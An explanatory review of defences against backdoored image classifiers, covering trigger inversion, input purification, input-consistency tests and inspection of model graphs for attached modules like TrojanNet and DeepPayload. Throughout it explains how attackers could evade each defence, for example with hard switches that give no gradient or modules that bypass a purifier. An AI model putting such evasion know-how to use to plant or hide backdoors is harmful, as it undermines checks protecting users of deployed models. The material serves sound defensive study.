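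In *Gradient Shaping* (2024), Zhu, Tang and colleagues measured how much a trigger can be changed before it stops working. Their "trigger effective radius" is the smallest change within the trigger's area that makes an image lose the target label, averaged over many images. For ten existing attacks on CIFAR-10, they compared this radius with Neural Cleanse's AUC in detecting the backdoored models. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%.

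Attacks with a wider radius were easier to detect, and the radius accounted for 60% of the variation in AUC (r² = 0.60). Ten attacks can differ in many other ways, so this correlation alone doesn't show that tolerance was the cause. Zhu and colleagues got stronger evidence from a second experiment, in which they kept each attack's trigger but changed the poisoned data so that the backdoor responded to a narrower range of patterns. The table gives the AUC of four inversion methods against BadNets on CIFAR-10. K-Arm and Pixel are later methods that improve the search.

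| Detector | Ordinary BadNets | BadNets with a narrower radius |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 79.9% | 54.7% |
| TABOR | 84.0% | 56.1% |
| K-Arm | 85.3% | 60.1% |
| Pixel | 91.8% | 80.2% |

Three of the four dropped to near chance, while Pixel still ranked the models correctly about four times in five. The exact figures are uncertain because Zhu and colleagues trained only 24 backdoored models per attack, across three datasets and four kinds of network. TABOR's lead over Neural Cleanse on ordinary BadNets is also much smaller than its designers' account suggests.

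The search is like a ball rolling downhill towards a hole, with the trigger at the bottom. The ground slopes towards a wide hole from far away, but a narrow hole affects only the ground right next to it, so the ball usually settles somewhere else. Even a ball that comes close may jump over a narrow hole if the steps are too large. For a simplified function of one variable, Zhu and colleagues prove a formula in which the chance of finding the right hole rises with its size. Even with steps at most a tenth of the usual size, the AUC was still only about 55%.

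If tolerance always made a backdoor easier to detect, the narrower backdoor should also have worked less well on damaged images. Zhu and colleagues tested this with a standard set of corruptions, graded from 1 (mild) to 5 (severe). The table gives attack success rates for three of these corruptions.

| Corruption | Severity | Ordinary BadNets | Narrower radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 91.2% | 90.0% |
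| Brightness | 5 | 74.6% | 69.2% |
| Contrast | 1 | 70.0% | 76.6% |
| Contrast | 5 | 6.9% | 13.6% |
| JPEG | 1 | 71.4% | 69.4% |
| JPEG | 5 | 39.2% | 42.5% |

The narrower backdoor did about as well as the wider one under brightness changes and JPEG compression, and somewhat better under contrast changes. The comparison involves one model of each type, so differences of a few points may be chance. But there is no sign that narrowing the radius made the trigger less durable.

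This is probably because the radius measures the most harmful small change to the trigger, which a computer has to search for. JPEG compression does not target the backdoor, so a trigger can survive it and still have a small radius.

A theoretical result points towards a trade-off as well. It appears in Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors run by the U.S. intelligence community. A team at Indiana University, which included several of the researchers behind *Gradient Shaping*, defined a distance d between the task a backdoored model performs and the ordinary task, and proved that

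d ≤ (β/Z)·P(S)

S is the set of inputs on which adding the trigger activates the backdoor, and P(S) is how often such inputs occur in ordinary use. β describes how much more common triggered inputs are in the backdoored task than their untriggered originals are in the ordinary task, and Z is a scaling factor. A trigger that still works when slightly changed tends to enlarge S, which raises the limit on d, the distance between the two tasks. The team argues that a larger distance makes a backdoor easier to detect. False activations also increase the distance, because the backdoored and clean models disagree on those inputs too. But the theorem only limits the distance between tasks, and doesn't show that any particular search will find the trigger.

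### Would a tolerant module be easier to find?

Zhu and colleagues tested backdoors that a network had learned during training, so we can't directly answer this question for attached modules from their results. We can infer some of the answer from how the modules work.

A module that accepts damaged triggers is easier to activate by guessing, because more patterns work. In the sixteen-pixel example, a restorer that repairs up to three wrong pixels raises the number of working patterns from 1 to 697 out of 65,536. A defender who knew which pixels the module read and tried random black-and-white patterns would need about 94 attempts on average, instead of 65,536.

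A gradient search also needs a slope that leads to one of those patterns. If the module's output rises gradually as a pattern gets closer to the trigger, a tolerant module will probably be easier to find, for the same reason that a tolerant poisoned model is. Training TrojanNet's module on damaged triggers might well produce this gradual rise, since its outputs would no longer be close to zero for every pattern that nearly matches the trigger.

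DeepPayload shows that a module can tolerate changes to its trigger even when its output has no slope for a search to follow. Its detector tolerates changes in size and angle, but the hard switch after the detector has a slope of zero everywhere except at the threshold. A search that uses only the model's final output therefore gets no gradient from the module, however close the pattern is to the trigger. A defender who opened the model could search for images that raise the detector's own estimate. That search would have a slope to follow, and the detector's tolerance would probably help it.

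An attacker who wants a backdoor to tolerate damaged triggers may therefore be able to evade gradient searches by using a hard switch, but the tolerance will still cause false activations. A defender could find a module that misfires as often as DeepPayload's face-mask detector just by testing the model on enough clean images.

### Searching in the network's features

Neural Cleanse looks for a fixed patch, so it has trouble with triggers that change the whole image. Wang, Mei and colleagues instead looked for the trigger's effect inside the network (*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, 2022). They observed that a trigger drives a certain group of neurons to nearly the same values, whatever else the image shows.

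Their method, FeatureRE, splits the model after its last convolutional layer. The first part, E, turns an image into features, and the second part, C, turns the features into a label. The method trains a small network F to transform clean images and looks for a mask m over the features, not the pixels. It minimises

ℓ(y_t, C((1 − m)·E(x) + m·t))

where t is the average of the masked features over the images that F has transformed. Three limits keep the result plausible. F may change the images only slightly, the masked features must be nearly the same for every transformed image, and the mask may cover only about 5% of the features.

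Using only ten clean images per class, FeatureRE classified 93% of models correctly on average in tests where half the models had backdoors. TABOR did nearly as well on BadNets, at 93% against FeatureRE's 98%, but scored only 50% to 55% on triggers that bend, recolour or otherwise vary with the image. When Wang, Mei and colleagues trained a backdoor specifically to avoid the pattern FeatureRE searches for, FeatureRE's accuracy fell to 65%. That attack also reduced the model's accuracy on clean images to 87.4%, compared with 94.3% for ordinary BadNets.

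FeatureRE treats a label as a target if the recovered trigger succeeds more than 80% of the time, so it doesn't need the target to be an outlier among the labels. In a test where the trigger moved every class to the next one, making every label a target, it correctly identified nine of ten backdoored models and nine of ten clean ones. TrojanNet instead uses a separate trigger for each label, but a fixed threshold should work there too.

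FeatureRE would still face the gradient problem, and the place where it splits the model would probably create a second problem. TrojanNet's module runs beside the host and joins it only at the output, so its signal never passes through the host's last convolutional layer. A defender who applied FeatureRE there would be examining the features of a clean network. To have a chance of recovering the trigger, the defender would have to notice the module first and include its neurons in the search.

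### Searching with an image generator

More recent work tries to keep the search from returning adversarial noise. Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, in *DISTIL* (2025), use a diffusion model to generate the pattern. They start from random noise and, at each denoising step, push the emerging picture x in the direction that increases

log(f(y_target | x) / f(y_source | x))

DISTIL guides a diffusion model toward patterns that make the suspect classifier f more confident in the possible target label and less confident in another label, the source. The diffusion model was trained on real images, so it tends to produce shapes and textures rather than arbitrary pixel values. DISTIL also adds a little random noise at each step, because noise tends to stop adversarial perturbations from working.

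Finally, DISTIL adds the recovered pattern to clean images of the source class and measures how far the classifier's outputs shift. The model's score is the largest shift for any pair of labels. Mirzaei and colleagues call the method data-free, which is true of the reconstruction, but this scoring step needs some clean images.

On BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored models, DISTIL was 88.5% accurate on average, compared with about 59% for Neural Cleanse. The TrojanNN attack in that test is the neuron-exciting attack from the Neural Cleanse experiments and is unrelated to TrojanNet. Results on models from the TrojAI programme are more mixed. The table gives accuracies for the image-classification rounds that Mirzaei and colleagues used.

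| TrojAI round | Neural Cleanse | K-Arm | DISTIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.1% | 91.3% | 83.1% |
| 1 | 72.1% | 90.0% | 82.9% |
| 2 | 63.0% | 76.4% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 61.4% | 82.0% | 78.4% |
| 4 | 58.6% | 79.3% | 84.6% |
| 11 | 52.9% | 61.7% | 80.4% |

K-Arm, a method from 2021, did better than DISTIL in three of the six rounds. K-Arm averaged 80.1% and DISTIL 81.4%, so the claim that DISTIL beats the alternatives by large margins doesn't hold here. DISTIL's advantage is consistency. It stayed close to 80% in round 11, where Neural Cleanse was hardly better than guessing.

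The diffusion model seems to be responsible for much of that. When Mirzaei and colleagues gave DISTIL clean images and then replaced the diffusion model with a direct search over pixels, accuracy fell by 10 to 26.5 points, depending on the round.

DISTIL's threat model covers only poisoned training data, and its main experiments include no attached modules. It would probably miss TrojanNet, because its diffusion model follows the classifier's gradient and TrojanNet's module contributes almost nothing to that gradient. The scoring step is a second obstacle because it adds the pattern to the image's pixel values instead of replacing them. Even a correctly recovered trigger would therefore look different on every image, and the module responds only to the exact pattern.

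### What the TrojAI programme found

TrojAI began work in 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the U.S. intelligence community, and ran its tests in rounds. The National Institute of Standards and Technology kept a set of clean and backdoored models on its servers, and research teams submitted detectors without seeing those models. Later rounds released fewer example models for the teams to practise on, in some cases only one clean and one backdoored.

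Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. Inversion methods performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds. The main alternative, looking for statistical oddities in the weights, was faster but worked best on small models.

Much of the progress came from adapting the search to a particular kind of model. In a round on object detectors, teams had ten minutes per model, while older scanners such as Neural Cleanse needed about 50 hours. ODSCAN, a method from one of the TrojAI teams, took a few hundred seconds. It concentrates on the most promising boxes and restricts the trigger to simple polygons. It averaged 94% accuracy over two rounds. On models from one of those rounds, DISTIL reached 63.7%, the best result in a comparison that did not include ODSCAN. DISTIL may be more general, but a defender who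 knows what kind of trigger to expect can achieve much higher accuracy.

Reese and colleagues also describe "natural trojans", weaknesses that models develop without an attacker. For example, a network may learn to associate cows with grass, and someone could exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. Inversion also finds these patterns, which causes some false alarms. Another TrojAI method, Ex-Ray, checks whether a recovered trigger changes the same internal features that already distinguish the two classes. If so, it treats the trigger as natural. Adding this check improved Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25%.

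TrojAI studied only backdoors hidden in a model's weights, not those in its architecture. Reese and colleagues argue that a buyer can compare the delivered network with well-known published designs, and that the supplier would have to justify any difference. That choice was reasonable, but it means that none of TrojAI's results measure how well inversion finds an attached module. The main experiments in *Neural Cleanse*, *Gradient Shaping* and *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* don't include such a module either. TrojanNet's designers ran the test of Neural Cleanse on their own attack, and they had good reason to want the detector to fail.

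## Cleaning inputs before the model sees them

Trigger inversion can miss an attached module. The car maker could leave the classifier as it is and clean every camera image first, so that any trigger is removed before it reaches the module. This defence, called input purification, doesn't require knowing the trigger, the target label, or whether the classifier has a backdoor. But the cleaning must leave stop signs recognisable.

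### Rebuilding only what is typical

An autoencoder trained on clean road signs reproduces their typical features, so it tends to replace a yellow sticker on a stop sign with plain red. It copies the sticker if it compresses the image too little, but too much compression may turn the 30 on a speed limit sign into an 80.

*Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* reports an early test of input cleaning against the paper's own attack, c-BaN, in which a network generates triggers that vary in pattern and position. The researchers trained an autoencoder on clean images and passed every input through it. On handwritten digits, this stopped the attack and lowered clean accuracy by less than 1%. On CIFAR-10, attack success fell only from about 100% to about 75%, and clean accuracy fell by 4.8 points from about 92%. CIFAR-10's photographs contain much more detail than digits, so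 they were harder for the autoencoder to reconstruct.

Cruder cleaning did more damage to both the attacks and clean accuracy. When the researchers shrank CIFAR-10 images to half their width and height and enlarged them again, the attacks still succeeded 57% to 67% of the time, and clean accuracy dropped by more than 15 points.

Tests by Pang and colleagues showed that TrojanNet is easier to stop. This is because an autoencoder only has to damage TrojanNet's patch slightly.

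### Filters trained for the classifier

An autoencoder that only tries to reproduce images has no way of knowing which details the classifier needs. Do, Harikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering*, included the suspect classifier in the training. Their variational filter, VIF, turns an image x into a filtered image x° and minimises

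L = −log p(y | x°) + λ₁‖x° − x‖ + λ₂·D(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is small when the classifier gives the filtered image its correct label y, and the second is small when the filtered image looks like the original. In the third, z is the code and q is the distribution of codes that the encoder produces for x. D measures how far q is from p, a standard bell-shaped distribution that is the same for every image. If q matched p for every image, the code would carry no information about the image.

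Averaged over all images, the third term is at least as large as the mutual information between an image and its code, so raising λ₂ forces the filter to discard more information. Do and colleagues found that both the trigger and the useful content got through when λ₂ was low. They set λ₂ to 0.003.

Their adversarial filter, AIF, is trained against a second network that generates patches to push the classifier towards a random label even after filtering. By learning to undo these patches, AIF learns which details are dangerous and can keep more of the others.

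Do and colleagues tested both filters on five attacks that each succeeded at least 99.4% of the time without a defence. The table gives attack success rates after filtering. "Plain" is a filter trained with only the first two terms of the loss. The patch attack uses 20 different patches, and the two blend attacks mix faint noise or pictures into the whole image. The input-aware attack makes a new trigger for each image.

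| Attack | CIFAR-10, plain | CIFAR-10, VIF | CIFAR-10, AIF | Traffic signs, plain | Traffic signs, VIF | Traffic signs, AIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | 2.3% | 2.5% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Noise blend | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Picture blend | 37.5% | 10.5% | 2.0% | 52.3% | 12.1% | 7.5% |
| Input-aware | 16.4% | 3.1% | 5.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| WaNet | 4.8% | 4.0% | 1.2% | 9.8% | 3.7% | 0.5% |

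The blended pictures were the hardest to remove, probably because they look more like ordinary image content than noise does. On traffic signs, VIF and AIF lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.6 points. On CIFAR-10, where the classifiers had scored 94% to 95%, VIF lowered accuracy by 6.4 to 8.0 points and AIF by 4.3 to 5.6.

For CIFAR-10, the filters were trained on 7,000 clean, labelled images. With only 350 images, VIF still cut the input-aware attack's success rate to 4.7%, but clean accuracy fell by 11.3 points.

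Removing the trigger doesn't always restore the correct classification. When the patches grew to 23×23 pixels, about half of a CIFAR-10 image, VIF held attack success to 7.2%, but the classifier labeled only about 17% of the filtered images correctly.

Do and colleagues also propose classifying each image with and without the filter and rejecting it if the labels differ. With VIF, this rejected 0.5% to 1.3% of clean traffic signs and about 11% of clean CIFAR-10 images. The method preserves accuracy on the images it accepts, but a car would still need a way to determine whether to stop when an image is rejected.

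In all five attacks, the classifier had learned the backdoor in training. AIF's opponent finds its patches by following the classifier's gradients. TrojanNet's module contributes almost no gradient, so the opponent would probably learn little from it. VIF doesn't need to find a trigger first.

### Cutting out the suspicious part

Filtering changes the whole image to remove what may be a small sticker. In *Februus*, Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019) tried to replace only the sticker. Their method looks for it with GradCAM, a tool that draws a heat map of the regions that contributed most to a classifier's answer. GradCAM calculates how strongly the winning label's score depends on each feature in the last convolutional layer, then maps the influential features back to the image. If a sticker makes the classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the sticker should be the hottest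 area on the map.

Februus replaces the image region that most influences the model's prediction with grey. Leaving the grey patch in place can lower accuracy by up to 10 points, so a second network repaints it. That network was trained to fill random holes in clean, unlabelled images. During training, one critic network scored how real the whole image looked, and another scored only the repainted part.

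| Dataset | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.25% | 90.8% | 90.2% |
| German traffic signs | 100% | 0.00% | 96.8% | 95.1% |
| Belgian traffic signs | 100% | 0.12% | 97.0% | 95.6% |
| Faces | 100% | 0.00% | 91.9% | 91.8% |

Februus caused almost no loss of performance on faces, close to the zero loss that Doan and colleagues claim. On traffic signs, it caused about one extra mistake for every 60 to 70 clean signs.

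Februus was less effective when the trigger wasn't a fixed sticker that worked on everyone. Doan and colleagues built a face recogniser whose backdoor was meant to respond only when certain people wore the trigger, and Februus cut the attack's success rate from 97.95% to 15.24%. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* tested Februus against its three attacks on CIFAR-10, and they still succeeded 72% to 82% of the time.

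Do and colleagues got even worse results. In their test, the patch attack still worked on 21% of traffic signs after Februus was applied, and clean accuracy fell by 35 points. They explain in their supplement that they had no script for training the repainting network, so they used a simple fill-in function instead. They also chose one setting to suit the patch attack and kept it for the other four attacks. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well Februus works as designed, though it does suggest that the repainting and the settings matter a great deal.

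None of these tests included an attached module, and Februus would probably fail to locate a module's trigger. With TrojanNet, a heat map drawn from the host's last convolutional layer would show the parts of the image that raise the host's own score for "speed limit", not the patch that determined the answer.

DeepPayload's switch multiplies the host's output by zero when the trigger is present, so the label's score doesn't depend on the host's features and the heat map would be blank. The defender couldn't use a blank map to locate the sticker, but it would be a strong warning, because an ordinary classifier should hardly ever produce one.

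### Noise followed by repair

Februus requires access to the classifier's internal layers, which a customer who reaches the classifier over a network doesn't have. ZIP, from *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification*, works without that access. It blurs the image to destroy the trigger, then rebuilds the image with a pre-trained model.

In *SampDetox* (2024), Yang, Jia and colleagues looked more closely at how much damage a trigger can withstand. They added random noise to images from ten attacks on CIFAR-10 until each backdoor stopped working. Faint triggers failed under weak noise, and the triggers that survived stronger noise were easy to see. They concluded that a defender can erase faint triggers by adding a little noise to the whole image, and can find the tougher ones because they are visible.

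SampDetox first adds weak noise to the whole image and removes it with a diffusion model. The diffusion model was trained on clean images, so it restores ordinary regions well but conspicuous triggers badly. SampDetox then compares the result with the original image pixel by pixel, adds stronger noise where they differ, and runs the diffusion model again.

This reduced attack success from 91–100% to 1.5–11.0%. Clean accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.6 points. The hardest case was SIG, whose wave pattern covers the whole image. The weak noise alone left SIG's attack success at 92.3%. Both steps together cut it to 11.0%, but the classifier then labelled only 65% of the cleaned images correctly.

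It is uncertain whether tough triggers are always visible for attached modules. The networks in this study developed their tolerance while training on poisoned data, whereas an attached module's tolerance depends on how the attacker trained its detector. TrojanNet already shows that a visible trigger need not be tough, since its high-contrast black-and-white patch fails under very weak noise.

### Testing one region at a time

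*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) combines the selective repainting of Februus with black-box access. Its method, TRIM, which was new in September 2026, splits the image into regions with Segment Anything, a general tool for outlining objects. It discards very small regions and those covering more than a quarter of the image, since the large ones probably show the main object or the background.

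TRIM then repaints the remaining regions one at a time, reclassifies the image each time, and marks a region as suspicious if the label changes. Finally, it repaints all the marked regions together and classifies the result. It also keeps a record of what it has examined, so it can identify a familiar sticker without retesting it.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy compared TRIM with ZIP, ShrinkPad (which shrinks and pads the image), and FLARE (which looks for suspicious inputs). The table gives averages over five attacks with 3×3-pixel triggers.

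| Defence | CIFAR-10, attack success | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | ImageNet-10, attack success | ImageNet-10, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 91.9% | 78.5% | 81.6% |
| ShrinkPad | 8.8% | 73.3% | 38.4% | 63.0% |
| ZIP | 35.2% | 80.2% | 42.6% | 61.5% |
| FLARE | 18.6% | 70.4% | 13.5% | 60.2% |
| TRIM | 3.8% | 85.8% | 5.1% | 76.8% |

One of the five attacks on ImageNet-10 succeeded only 10.5% of the time without a defence, about the rate expected by chance with ten classes. Excluding it raises the average success rate without a defence to 95.4% and slightly lowers the average with TRIM, to 4.8%.

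The baseline results call for more caution. With ZIP, one clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 still succeeded 88.2% of the time in this comparison, but only 2.1% of the time in tests by Yang and colleagues. The two groups used different classifiers and settings, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy enlarged the images from 32×32 to 224×224 pixels, but the gap still shows how much a purifier's score can vary between research groups. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy did not compare TRIM with SampDetox, so their results don't show whether TRIM improves on it.

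TRIM did worst against input-aware triggers, which still succeeded 16.3% of the time. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge that TRIM can miss a weak trigger while a stronger one in the same image keeps the label fixed. TRIM also ignores large regions, so it doesn't seem suited to triggers that cover the whole picture, such as WaNet's bending of the image, which they did not test.

Speed is another limit. Repainting one region with a diffusion model took 5.9 seconds, and a typical ImageNet-10 image had about 50 regions to test. A simpler fill-in method took 0.02 seconds per region. After 1,000 images, TRIM's memory had cut the share of regions that needed repainting to 28%, but a car would still need the simpler method.

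TRIM could also mistake part of a clean traffic sign for a trigger, because a small region can legitimately determine the correct label. If TRIM repainted the 3 on a 30 sign, the classifier would probably change its label, and TRIM would treat the digit as a trigger. TRIM's false positive rate on clean images was between 2.9% and 6.2% in the tests that measured it, but none of those tests used traffic signs.

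TRIM's test for a trigger should also work on an attached module, since it uses only the output label and needs no gradient. Repainting a sticker that activates DeepPayload would restore the host network's answer. But TrojanNet's patch is so small that TRIM may well discard it before testing it.

### Looking for labels that are too stable

A defender can also detect triggered images by damaging them, without trying to clean them. STRIP blends a suspicious image with other images and measures how much the classifier's predictions vary. A clean stop sign blended with a hundred different pictures should receive many different labels. If every blend is labeled "speed limit", something in the suspicious image is overriding the images blended with it.

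The measure is the average entropy over N blends:

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ pₙᵢ log pₙᵢ

where pₙᵢ is the probability of label i for blend n. Entropy is low when the classifier is sure of its answer and high when it spreads its probabilities over many labels. The defender measures H on clean images, picks a threshold that would wrongly flag, say, 5% of them, and flags every image that scores below it.

With that threshold and 100 blends, Do and colleagues found that STRIP missed at most 0.2% of images with patch triggers on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, but 96% to 99% of those with input-aware or WaNet triggers, which stop working when another picture is mixed in. In their supplement, they report that STRIP also missed 97% of blended pictures on CIFAR-10 and 58% on traffic signs, although in the main text they list these among the attacks it handles.

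Blending should also break TrojanNet's exact pattern, so STRIP would probably miss it. DeepPayload's detector learned to recognise dim triggers, and it outputs the same probabilities whenever it fires. If it recognised the sticker in most of the blends, the entropy would be very low and STRIP would catch the backdoor.

*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a test called TeCo, which applies 15 corruptions, such as noise and blur, each at five levels of severity. For each corruption, TeCo records the first level at which the label changes, or 6 if the label never changes. It then calculates the standard deviation of the 15 numbers.

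A clean image tends to fail at similar severity levels under most corruptions, while a trigger may survive some corruptions completely and fail at the lowest level of others. With five corruptions, a clean image might have levels of 3, 3, 4, 3 and 4, with a standard deviation of 0.49, and a triggered image might have levels of 1, 6, 6, 1 and 6, with a standard deviation of 2.45. TeCo needs only the model's predicted labels, but it may have to classify an image 76 times.

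Liu and colleagues tested seven attacks on five datasets and report AUC scores about 10% higher than earlier tests. They suspect that the inconsistency comes from training one network on two goals, classifying clean images and responding to the trigger. Attaching a module does not change the host network's training, so if they are right, their results may not apply to modular backdoors.

The arithmetic suggests that how a module's tolerance varies across corruptions would matter more. TrojanNet would probably fail at level 1 under almost every corruption, which gives a standard deviation near zero and makes the image look clean. DeepPayload's detector was trained on changes in brightness but not on blur or noise, so it might survive some corruptions much better than others, and TeCo could then detect the backdoor.

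### Purification against restoration

Suppose the attacker puts a restorer R in front of the trigger detector, and the car maker puts a purifier F in front of the whole model. The switch equation becomes

y = g·h(R(F(x))) + f(F(x))·(1 − h(R(F(x))))

The restorer now works only from the purified image, so it can't recover anything about the trigger that the purifier has erased. But if the module can still read the original image, the equation is

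y = g·h(R(x)) + f(F(x))·(1 − h(R(x)))

and the purifier has no effect on the detector. This could happen if a developer built the purifier into the network, just before the host's first layer. TrojanNet's module takes its pixels directly from the network's input, so it would bypass the purifier. Cleaning the image in the application, before it reaches the model file, closes that route unless the attacker can alter the application as well. The purifier must also come from a trustworthy source, because a backdoored denoiser can preserve the trigger.

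When the purifier is in the right place, the outcome depends on how much it can remove before the sign becomes unreadable. Yang and colleagues measured this trade-off for the weak noise in SampDetox. The table shows their results without the second cleaning step, averaged over five attacks with faint triggers.

| Steps of noise | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27.6% | 92.1% |
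| 10 | 13.0% | 91.2% |
| 20 | 1.7% | 90.7% |
| 30 | 1.7% | 86.8% |
| 40 | 1.7% | 82.3% |

Twenty cleaning steps defeated these backdoors with little loss of clean accuracy. If a module that tolerated more damage to the trigger required 40 steps, clean accuracy would fall by another eight points.

Yang and colleagues also prove that each step of noise makes clean and triggered images harder to tell apart, or at least no easier. For a single clean image x and its triggered version x_b, the statistical distance between the noisy versions is

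D = ‖x_b − x‖² / (2σ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise relative to the image. Doubling the noise cuts the distance to a quarter but never to zero.

Much of the information in a high-contrast trigger can survive noise. With noise whose standard deviation is a fifth of the range from black to white, a detector that knew the trigger of sixteen black and white pixels could still distinguish it 99.4% of the time from a copy with one pixel flipped. TrojanNet's module failed at a twentieth of that noise because of how it was trained, although the pattern was still readable.

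If SampDetox uses the usual noise schedule for diffusion models, it adds noise of at most about a fifth of the range at its recommended setting. That much noise alone would not stop a well-trained detector from finding such a patch. SampDetox would have to rely on the diffusion model to redraw the patch as ordinary background, and a restorer would have to work with whatever traces remained.

No published experiment appears to test a purifier against a module that restores triggers. The tests by Pang and colleagues cover only their strict version of TrojanNet and don't show how a module like DeepPayload would fare.

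The evidence on whether attackers can prepare for cleaning is mixed, and it comes from poisoned networks. Xue and colleagues trained a backdoor on compressed triggers, and it survived compression. But *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* reports that resizing, cropping and flipping weakened its attacks about as much when the training included those treatments as when it didn't. An attacker would also have to guess which purifier the buyer will use, because the buyer can choose one, or change its strength, after the model arrives.

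## Finding and removing the attached module

Purification leaves the module in the model, where it can still respond to any trigger that the purifier misses. The car maker could instead look for the module in the model file and delete it. Attached modules are weakest against this defense because they add operations that the host doesn't need, whereas a poisoned network can have exactly the same layers and number of weights as a clean one.

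### What an inspector can compare

Many model files, such as those in the widely supported ONNX format, contain a computation graph, which lists the model's operations and the connections between them. An inspector who has such a file can make four checks.

| Check | What else the inspector needs | Reveals a trained module | Reveals a branch without weights | Reveals edited weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
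| Compare the graph | The published architecture | Yes | Yes | No |
| Look for a bypass | Nothing | Usually | Usually | No |
| Count the parameters | The published count | Yes | No | No |
| Compare the hash | The original file's hash | Yes | Yes | Yes |

VGG16 is a single chain of 13 convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. Attaching TrojanNet adds a mask, five small fully connected layers and a merge layer to the graph. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a survey, advises developers to keep a specification of the intended architecture so that they can check for such additions. It also shows how clean source code can compile into a file with an added branch, so the inspector has to examine the delivered file as well as the code.

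An inspector can look for a bypass without knowing the intended architecture. In VGG16, every path from the image to the labels runs through all 16 layers. TrojanNet adds a path that shares only the input and the merge layer with the host, and DeepPayload's detector creates a similar bypass. Legitimate branches usually look different. For example, one of the face recognisers that Tang and colleagues attacked splits into two branches after its first three convolutional layers and later adds them together.

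A branch can also rejoin the host network shortly before the output, as the checkerboard detector by Bober-Irizar and colleagues does. The inspector should therefore look for any path that skips most of the network.

Counting parameters is a cruder but exact check. TrojanNet adds very few to VGG16's roughly 138 million, but even one extra parameter changes the total. Changing the number of labels also changes the total, by a predictable 4,097 parameters per label.

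### When the checks fail

A company that designs its own network may have no published architecture to compare it with. Even for a standard network, an exact comparison can reject files with no attached module, because software that prepares a model for a phone often merges neighbouring layers to speed up the model.

*ShadowLogic* (2025), a paper on backdoors in language models, describes OODTE, a tool that tests the changes ONNX's optimiser makes to a graph. Such tests typically run the model before and after a change and compare the outputs. They can catch a faulty conversion, but they would miss an added backdoor unless one of the test inputs contained the trigger.

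According to *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, graph inspection also often misses added operations that the attacker has disguised or built into the host's own layers.

If the supplier delivers the model as a sealed file, the buyer can't inspect the graph. In *DeepPayload*, Li and colleagues recommend encrypting model files and running them in secure hardware, which makes it harder for an attacker to add a module. But the same measures would hide a module that the supplier had added before encryption.

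Li and colleagues also suggest adding random, useless connections to a model so that an attacker can't easily find its input and output. This conflicts with their advice to scan models for strange structures, because the useless connections would look strange too.

An attacker who edits existing weights changes neither the graph nor the parameter count. Only a comparison with the original file or its hash is sure to reveal the change.

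### Hashes, signatures and scans

A matching hash shows that two files are the same, but not who made them. A digital signature also identifies the publisher, who signs the hash with a private key so that anyone with the matching public key can check it. A redistributor who attached a module couldn't produce the original publisher's signature for the altered file.

A signature doesn't show that the model is safe, because a malicious supplier can sign a backdoored one. Legitimate changes, such as fine-tuning a model or converting it for a phone, produce a new file that whoever made the change has to sign. The buyer then has to trust that person as well as the original publisher.

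Checking a model on delivery can't detect a later replacement, so Li and colleagues recommend checking the model file's signature while the application is running.

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) proposes a defense against attackers who tamper with the code that calculates the training loss. An expert checks the model's computation graph, signs it and publishes it with the model's code. At every training step, the software compares its own graph with the signed one and requires an exact match. The attacker's additions would fail this check because they would require extra passes through the model, which would change the graph. A buyer could make the same comparison on a delivered model, as long as no legitimate conversion had altered its graph.

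*ShadowLogic* points out that two security systems built around ONNX, HE-MAN and InferONNX, assume that the graph they receive is authentic. It recommends standards for verifying graphs, registries of signed models, and tools that compare versions of a model.

Scanning is already widespread. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* cites a scan of Hugging Face, a large public model repository, that found 352,000 issues in 51,700 models. This total doesn't show how many models had backdoors. Scanners can also miss a module made of ordinary network operations, as VirusTotal's scanners did with DeepPayload.

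### Looking for neurons that respond to small patterns

Tang and colleagues proposed a way to detect their own attack. For each neuron in selected layers, the defender searches for a small pattern that activates it strongly. The search starts from an image of zeros and minimises

L = γ|x| − |f(x)|²

where f(x) is the neuron's activity, |x| is the sum of the pixel values, and γ is 0.01. A pixel becomes brighter only if this increases the neuron's activity enough to outweigh the penalty on |x|. Neurons with unusually small patterns are suspicious.

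This suits TrojanNet because its mask passes only sixteen pixels to the module. Changing any other pixel increases the penalty without affecting the module's neurons, so their patterns can't extend beyond the trigger's position. A neuron in the host's later layers usually responds to a much larger part of the image.

The search also avoids the weak gradients that protect TrojanNet from Neural Cleanse, because it measures hidden neurons directly instead of working back from the model's output. Tang and colleagues tested a second detector, NeuronInspect, which draws heat maps of the pixels that influence each label and looks for unusual ones. Both detectors caught two poisoning attacks on traffic signs but gave the TrojanNet model about the same score as a clean one.

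There is very little evidence that the neuron-level detector works. Tang and colleagues show only one example, a TrojanNet neuron whose pattern correctly indicates the trigger's position. They do not report a detection rate or a false alarm rate, and they leave further work for later.

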